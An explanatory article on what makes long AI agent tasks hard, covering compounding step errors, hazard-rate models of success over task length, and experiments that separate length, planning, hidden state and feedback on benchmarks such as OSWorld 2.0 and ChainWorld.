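The features that make tasks hard tend to increase together. *OSWorld 2.0* uses the same screen, mouse and keyboard interface as the original benchmark, but its tasks take about ten times as many steps and 48 times as much human time. They also involve an average of 2.44 programs or websites, up from 1.35, and some of them change while the agent is working. Claude Opus 4.8 completes 83.5 percent of the old tasks and 20.6 percent of the new ones, but the comparison can't show which of these changes lowered the score. To find out, researchers have to vary one feature and keep the rest of the task the same.

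### How errors add up

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, regardless of what happened before, and a single error ruins the task. It gets the first two steps right with probability $p \times p$, and all $n$ steps with probability

$$P(\text{success}) = p^n$$

Now suppose the agent also notices and repairs a share $r$ of its errors. Only the unrepaired ones count, so the risk per step falls from $1-p$ to $(1-p)(1-r)$:

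$$P(\text{success}) = \big(1 - (1-p)(1-r)\big)^n$$

For an agent that gets 99 percent of steps right, this gives:

| | 30 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No repairs | 74% | 5% |
| Nine in ten errors repaired | 97% | 74% |

Repairing nine in ten errors therefore offsets a tenfold increase in task length. This assumes that each repair fully undoes the error, which isn't always possible. In τ-bench, for example, an agent that exchanges the wrong item can't reverse the exchange.

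*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* turns the first formula around to find the length $H_s$ at which an agent succeeds with probability $s$:

$$H_s \approx \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task, and raising its accuracy to 99.9 percent extends that to 693 steps. The improvement would barely show on a test of single steps, where both agents would look almost perfect. Progress on short tasks can therefore seem to be slowing while the length of task that an agent can finish keeps growing exponentially, which is the illusion the paper's title refers to.

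The first formula fits the two desktop benchmarks well. Leading agents complete 79 to 83 percent of the original OSWorld tasks, which take about 30 steps. If the new tasks differed only in being 10.6 times as long, the formula would predict a completion rate between 8 and 14 percent. Claude Opus 4.7, sending one call per step, completed 13.9 percent. Length alone could produce a drop of this size, but it may not be the only cause, because more hidden state could have raised the risk of failure at each step while repairs lowered it.

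### Does the risk stay constant?

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) applied the same idea to METR's data, with minutes of human time in place of steps. If every minute carries the same risk of failure, the success rate falls exponentially with task length. An agent with a half-life of one hour completes half of all one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. This curve fitted the data about as well as METR's own, although it has one adjustable number instead of two. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them can fail the whole task, and that agents rarely recover from earlier mistakes.

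If the risk of failure were constant over time, an agent's time horizon at 80 percent success would be about a third of its horizon at 50 percent. Kwa and colleagues found that it was four to six times shorter, so agents do worse on short tasks than their half-life would suggest. People, by contrast, do better on long tasks than a constant risk would predict. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. At a constant risk, they would have completed about 0.4 percent of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20 percent.

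In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate after another researcher had fitted a more flexible curve. If $h$ is the 50 percent horizon and $t$ the human time of a task, the curve is

$$P(\text{success}) = 2^{-(t/h)^k}$$

With $k = 1$, the risk per minute is constant, and with $k$ below 1, it appears to fall as the task goes on. The best fit was about 0.6 for most AI models and 0.37 for people. The table shows what these values mean for three workers with the same 50 percent horizon.

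| Human time of the task | Constant risk (k = 1) | Agents (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the horizon | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| The horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Four times the horizon | 6% | 20% | 31% |

The curves differ most at very high success rates. METR's curve fits slightly better than this one, but it gives a 99 percent horizon 20 times longer. Ord concludes that nobody knows how long a task can be before an agent's success rate falls below 99 percent.

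An apparently falling risk could mean that agents settle into a task and make fewer mistakes later on. It could also come from mixing different tasks, as Ord had noted in a footnote in 2025. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 10 percent risk per hour and the other half a 60 percent risk:

| Length of task | Success, easy half | Success, hard half | Average | Apparent risk in the last hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
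| 1 hour | 90% | 40% | 65% | 35% |
| 2 hours | 81% | 16% | 48.5% | 25% |
| 3 hours | 73% | 6% | 40% | 18% |

The risk of failure stays constant within each task, yet it seems to halve by the third hour because nearly all the remaining successes are on easy tasks. Zhao (2026) goes further in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proving that no curve of the kind METR or Ord fitted, however precisely measured, can rule out a risk that rises within every task.

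Repeated attempts at the same task can partly show whether an agent's risk of failure changes as it works. If the risk is constant, an agent should succeed twice in a row at one-hour tasks as often as it succeeds once at two-hour tasks. Two successes in a row would be rarer than that if the risk fell during a task, and more common if it rose. Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no sign of a falling risk. For the five strongest models in the first data release, the risk seemed to rise. But this interpretation assumes that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a separate one-hour task.

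Zhao tested that assumption directly, on arithmetic rather than agent tasks. Each problem is a chain of calculations in which the model multiplies the last result by one given number and adds another. The short version has 24 steps, and the long version adds 24 more to the end. The open model Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts at the short version, but in only 573 of 800 at the long one. When the two versions had 48 and 96 steps, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b did 31.5 points worse on the first 48 steps in the long version than in the short one.

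For these models, $p^n$ overestimates success on long tasks because $p$ falls as $n$ grows. But when Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct result of step 24 and presented the second half as a new problem, its error rate returned to the level of a short problem. An agent might gain as much from splitting up its work, but only if it can verify the intermediate result.

### Many easy steps and a few dependent ones

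Long tasks usually need more planning as well as more steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* separates the two by giving the model the plan. The prompt contains a dictionary that maps common five-letter words to numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. It never has to decide what to do next, and it needs no outside knowledge.

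Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But within 15 turns, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B answering without written reasoning, had made an error in more than half of its runs. A model with a steady accuracy of 99 percent per turn would take 69 turns to reach that point. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns than smaller ones, although the task requires no more knowledge at turn 15 than at turn 1.

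Accuracy also fell from turn to turn. To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with ones they had written, and varied how many were wrong. When all the earlier answers were right, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect at turn 100. Models made more mistakes as the researchers inserted more wrong answers. This may be because language models learn to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and a text full of errors is likely to continue with more errors.

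Models trained to reason before answering did not have this problem. Qwen3's reasoning versions were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reasoning also let models carry out far more steps in a single turn. When asked to add many numbers in one turn, GPT-5 managed 2,176 with at least 80 percent accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepSeek-V3, which answered without reasoning, managed no more than six.

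Agents today generally reason before acting, so their own past errors may mislead them less than these experiments suggest. But in an agent task, a mistake can also change the environment. If the agent saves a wrong amount in a spreadsheet, ignoring its earlier messages won't correct the file.

The experiment shows that a long task can be hard even when it needs no planning. It doesn't show how much harder a task becomes when each step depends on the last. Zhao tried to measure this with a second set of problems, in which every calculation was written out in full and none needed an earlier result, but calls the comparison inconclusive. Doubling the number of calculations lowered accuracy on the shared ones by 3.6 points, compared with 9.5 points for the dependent chain. However, the error rate on the independent problems rose from only 0.1 percent to nearly 4 percent, so their odds of success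 fell by a larger factor. The independent problems also didn't require the model to look up numbers in a list, so dependence may not be the only reason for the difference in accuracy loss.

A desktop experiment comes closer to the planning that agents do. In *ChainWorld*, Siu, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built 347 chains of two to four existing OSWorld tasks, chosen so that the tasks in a chain wouldn't destroy each other's files. They ran each chain in two ways. In one, the agent received all the instructions at the start and had to keep track of what remained. In the other, it received each instruction only after finishing the previous one. Both versions allowed 75 steps per task in total.

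| Model | Whole chain completed, all at once | Whole chain completed, one at a time | Single tasks completed, all at once | Single tasks completed, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15% | 31% | 49% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11% | 17% | 32% | 50% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 5% | 10% | 23% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3% | 2% | 18% | 23% |

GPT-5.5 completed twice as many chains when it saw the same tasks one at a time rather than all at once, so managing several goals seems to be difficult in itself. Other differences between the two versions may also have contributed. An agent with all the instructions could spend most of its steps on the first task. The grader also checked that agent's work only at the end, when a later task might have spoiled an earlier result, whereas in the other version it checked each task as soon as the agent finished it.

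The single-task scores explain why so few chains succeed. If GPT-5.5 had an independent 49 percent chance of completing each task, it would complete about 14 percent of the chains, close to the measured 15. Failing one task therefore doesn't seem to make it much more likely to fail the others. The larger problem is that it completes fewer of the individual tasks in chains than on OSWorld, where it does them separately and scores 78.7 percent. This comparison is rough, because the chains use only about half of OSWorld's tasks and allow fewer steps for each. Still, the drop resembles Zhao's finding that the same steps become harder inside a longer problem.

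Longer chains were not always harder. When given everything at once, GPT-5.5 completed 24 percent of the chains of two, 4 percent of the chains of three and 13 percent of the chains of four. Siu and colleagues ran each chain only once and suspect that the mix of tasks differed between lengths. They do not treat length alone as a measure of difficulty.

### Large state and hidden state

A task can be hard because its state is large or because some of that state is hidden from the agent. A spreadsheet with 50,000 rows has a large state, but an agent can read all of it with one command. An expired password is a tiny piece of state that the agent may not know about until a login fails. Desktop benchmarks usually combine large and hidden state, while simpler experiments can separate them.

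Zhao's arithmetic problems include a test of list length alone, in which Qwen3-8B had to calculate the same 24 results from lists of 24 or 48 entries. The extra entries were irrelevant and visible, and they added only 144 tokens (word fragments) to the prompt, but accuracy fell by 11.5 points. Doubling the lists from 48 to 96 entries lowered gpt-oss-20b's accuracy by 16.9 points. The longer lists account for most of Qwen3-8B's extra errors in long problems and about half of gpt-oss-20b's. The models also wrote longer answers when the lists were longer, so it isn't clear whether they had trouble finding the right entry or lost track during their own reasoning.

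*MNIST-PRO* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) keeps the amount of information the same but hides most of it at any one time. The task is to identify handwritten digits from MNIST, a collection that modern vision models read almost perfectly. The model sees only a small window on the picture, which it can move up, down, left or right, and it has enough moves to cover the whole picture before it answers.

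All ten models recognised whole digits well but did clearly worse when they had to piece a digit together from glimpses. Some stopped looking too early. Others saw most of the strokes but combined them wrongly, or kept their first guess after later glimpses had contradicted it. A picture that merged all the glimpses could help, but it sometimes worked better when the model got it only at the end. Toh and colleagues suspect the half-finished pictures were confusing.

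The digit is the same in both versions, so this is good evidence that hidden state makes a task harder. But the comparison doesn't completely separate hidden state from length, because a model that sees the whole digit can answer in one step, while a model with a small window has to explore. In real work, too, an agent that doesn't know where an employee number is stored needs extra steps to find it, and each step is another chance to make a mistake.

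The scaffold can also hide state from the agent. In *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026), a program keeps a structured summary of the task for the agent. The researchers deleted one group of entries at a time from the agent's copy, without changing the task, the model or the instructions. Success fell for seven of the eight groups. The largest drops came from removing the record of progress, the latest observations and the list of places already searched. Removing the goal made no measurable difference, because the instructions already contained it.

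This experiment holds the task constant more strictly than *MNIST-PRO* does, and it shows that part of a task's apparent difficulty depends on the scaffold's memory. If the scaffold kept the account codes in view, an agent filing the expense claim in OSWorld 2.0 would have less to remember for the same task.

### When feedback helps

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) varied feedback while keeping the tasks the same. The researchers, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, ran six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-bench Pro. The models could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. After each submission, they were told whether the answer was correct in one condition, and only that it had been saved in the other.

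Being able to submit again helped on all five benchmarks. Learning whether an answer was correct mattered most on SWE-bench Pro and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, probably because these tasks offer few other ways to check an answer. An agent training a text classifier can measure its accuracy, but one adding a feature to a program can't see which details the hidden tests require.

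The feedback in this experiment was immediate and always correct, but it didn't identify what was wrong with an answer. It also let the models keep guessing until something passed. The benefit therefore came from both knowing that the work wasn't finished and being able to search by trial and error. Agents doing real work rarely have a perfect grader they can consult 999 times.

Clear feedback can even make an agent worse. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested how six small language models behave after a tool call fails and they see the error message. In the test, the models never chose the faulty call before the failure, but afterwards they repeated it word for word on 19 percent of items. All six became more likely to write the same call again. Most of the effect came from having the call's text in the conversation history, whatever the tool had replied. The effect resembles how wrong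 answers in the running-total task led to more wrong answers, and larger models that reason first may be less prone to it.

Feedback in long projects is often late or ambiguous, but none of these experiments makes it so. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues read transcripts of failed attempts and noticed that agents still had trouble where feedback was unclear or where they had to look for information themselves. The C compiler project is more direct evidence, because progress resumed once a new test showed each agent which files to suspect. But nobody ran the project with and without that test from the same starting point.

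### Do the three tiers form a ladder?

If single calls, code repositories and desktops were three rungs of a ladder, an agent should do better on any task from a lower rung than on one from a higher rung. Claude Opus 4.8 has scores on a shorter and a longer set of tasks for each tier:

| Tier | Shorter tasks | Success | Longer tasks | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | APIFlow-Bench, single subtasks | 96.0% | APIFlow-Bench, chains of 20 | 69.1% |
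| Code and command line | SWE-bench Verified | 88.6% | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 23.6% |
| Desktop | OSWorld | 83.5% | OSWorld 2.0 | 20.6% |

Within each column, success falls from one tier to the next, as the ladder predicts. But the model does better on short desktop tasks than on long chains of tool calls, and far better than on long command-line jobs. Differences within a tier are also larger than those between tiers in the first column, so a task's tier is a poor guide to whether an agent will complete it. The table doesn't measure the effect of length, because the scores come from different scaffolds and graders, and Terminal-Bench 4.0 selected tasks that were hard for current models.

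Ordering tasks by the amount of work doesn't consistently rank them by difficulty for AI either. Ord points out that AI can't solve some spatial puzzles that people can do in moments, but quickly finishes routine mathematics that would take people a very long time. Agent tasks include equally sharp contrasts. A team of agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler that can build Linux, but an agent can fail to close a pop-up that a person closes in seconds, because the pop-up moves between the agent's screenshot and its click.

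The two tasks differ in almost every feature, including length and feedback quality. Giving the agent a command that closes the pop-up would remove the timing problem and leave the rest of the booking unchanged. Comparing the agent's success with and without that command would measure how much of the difficulty comes from the interface.
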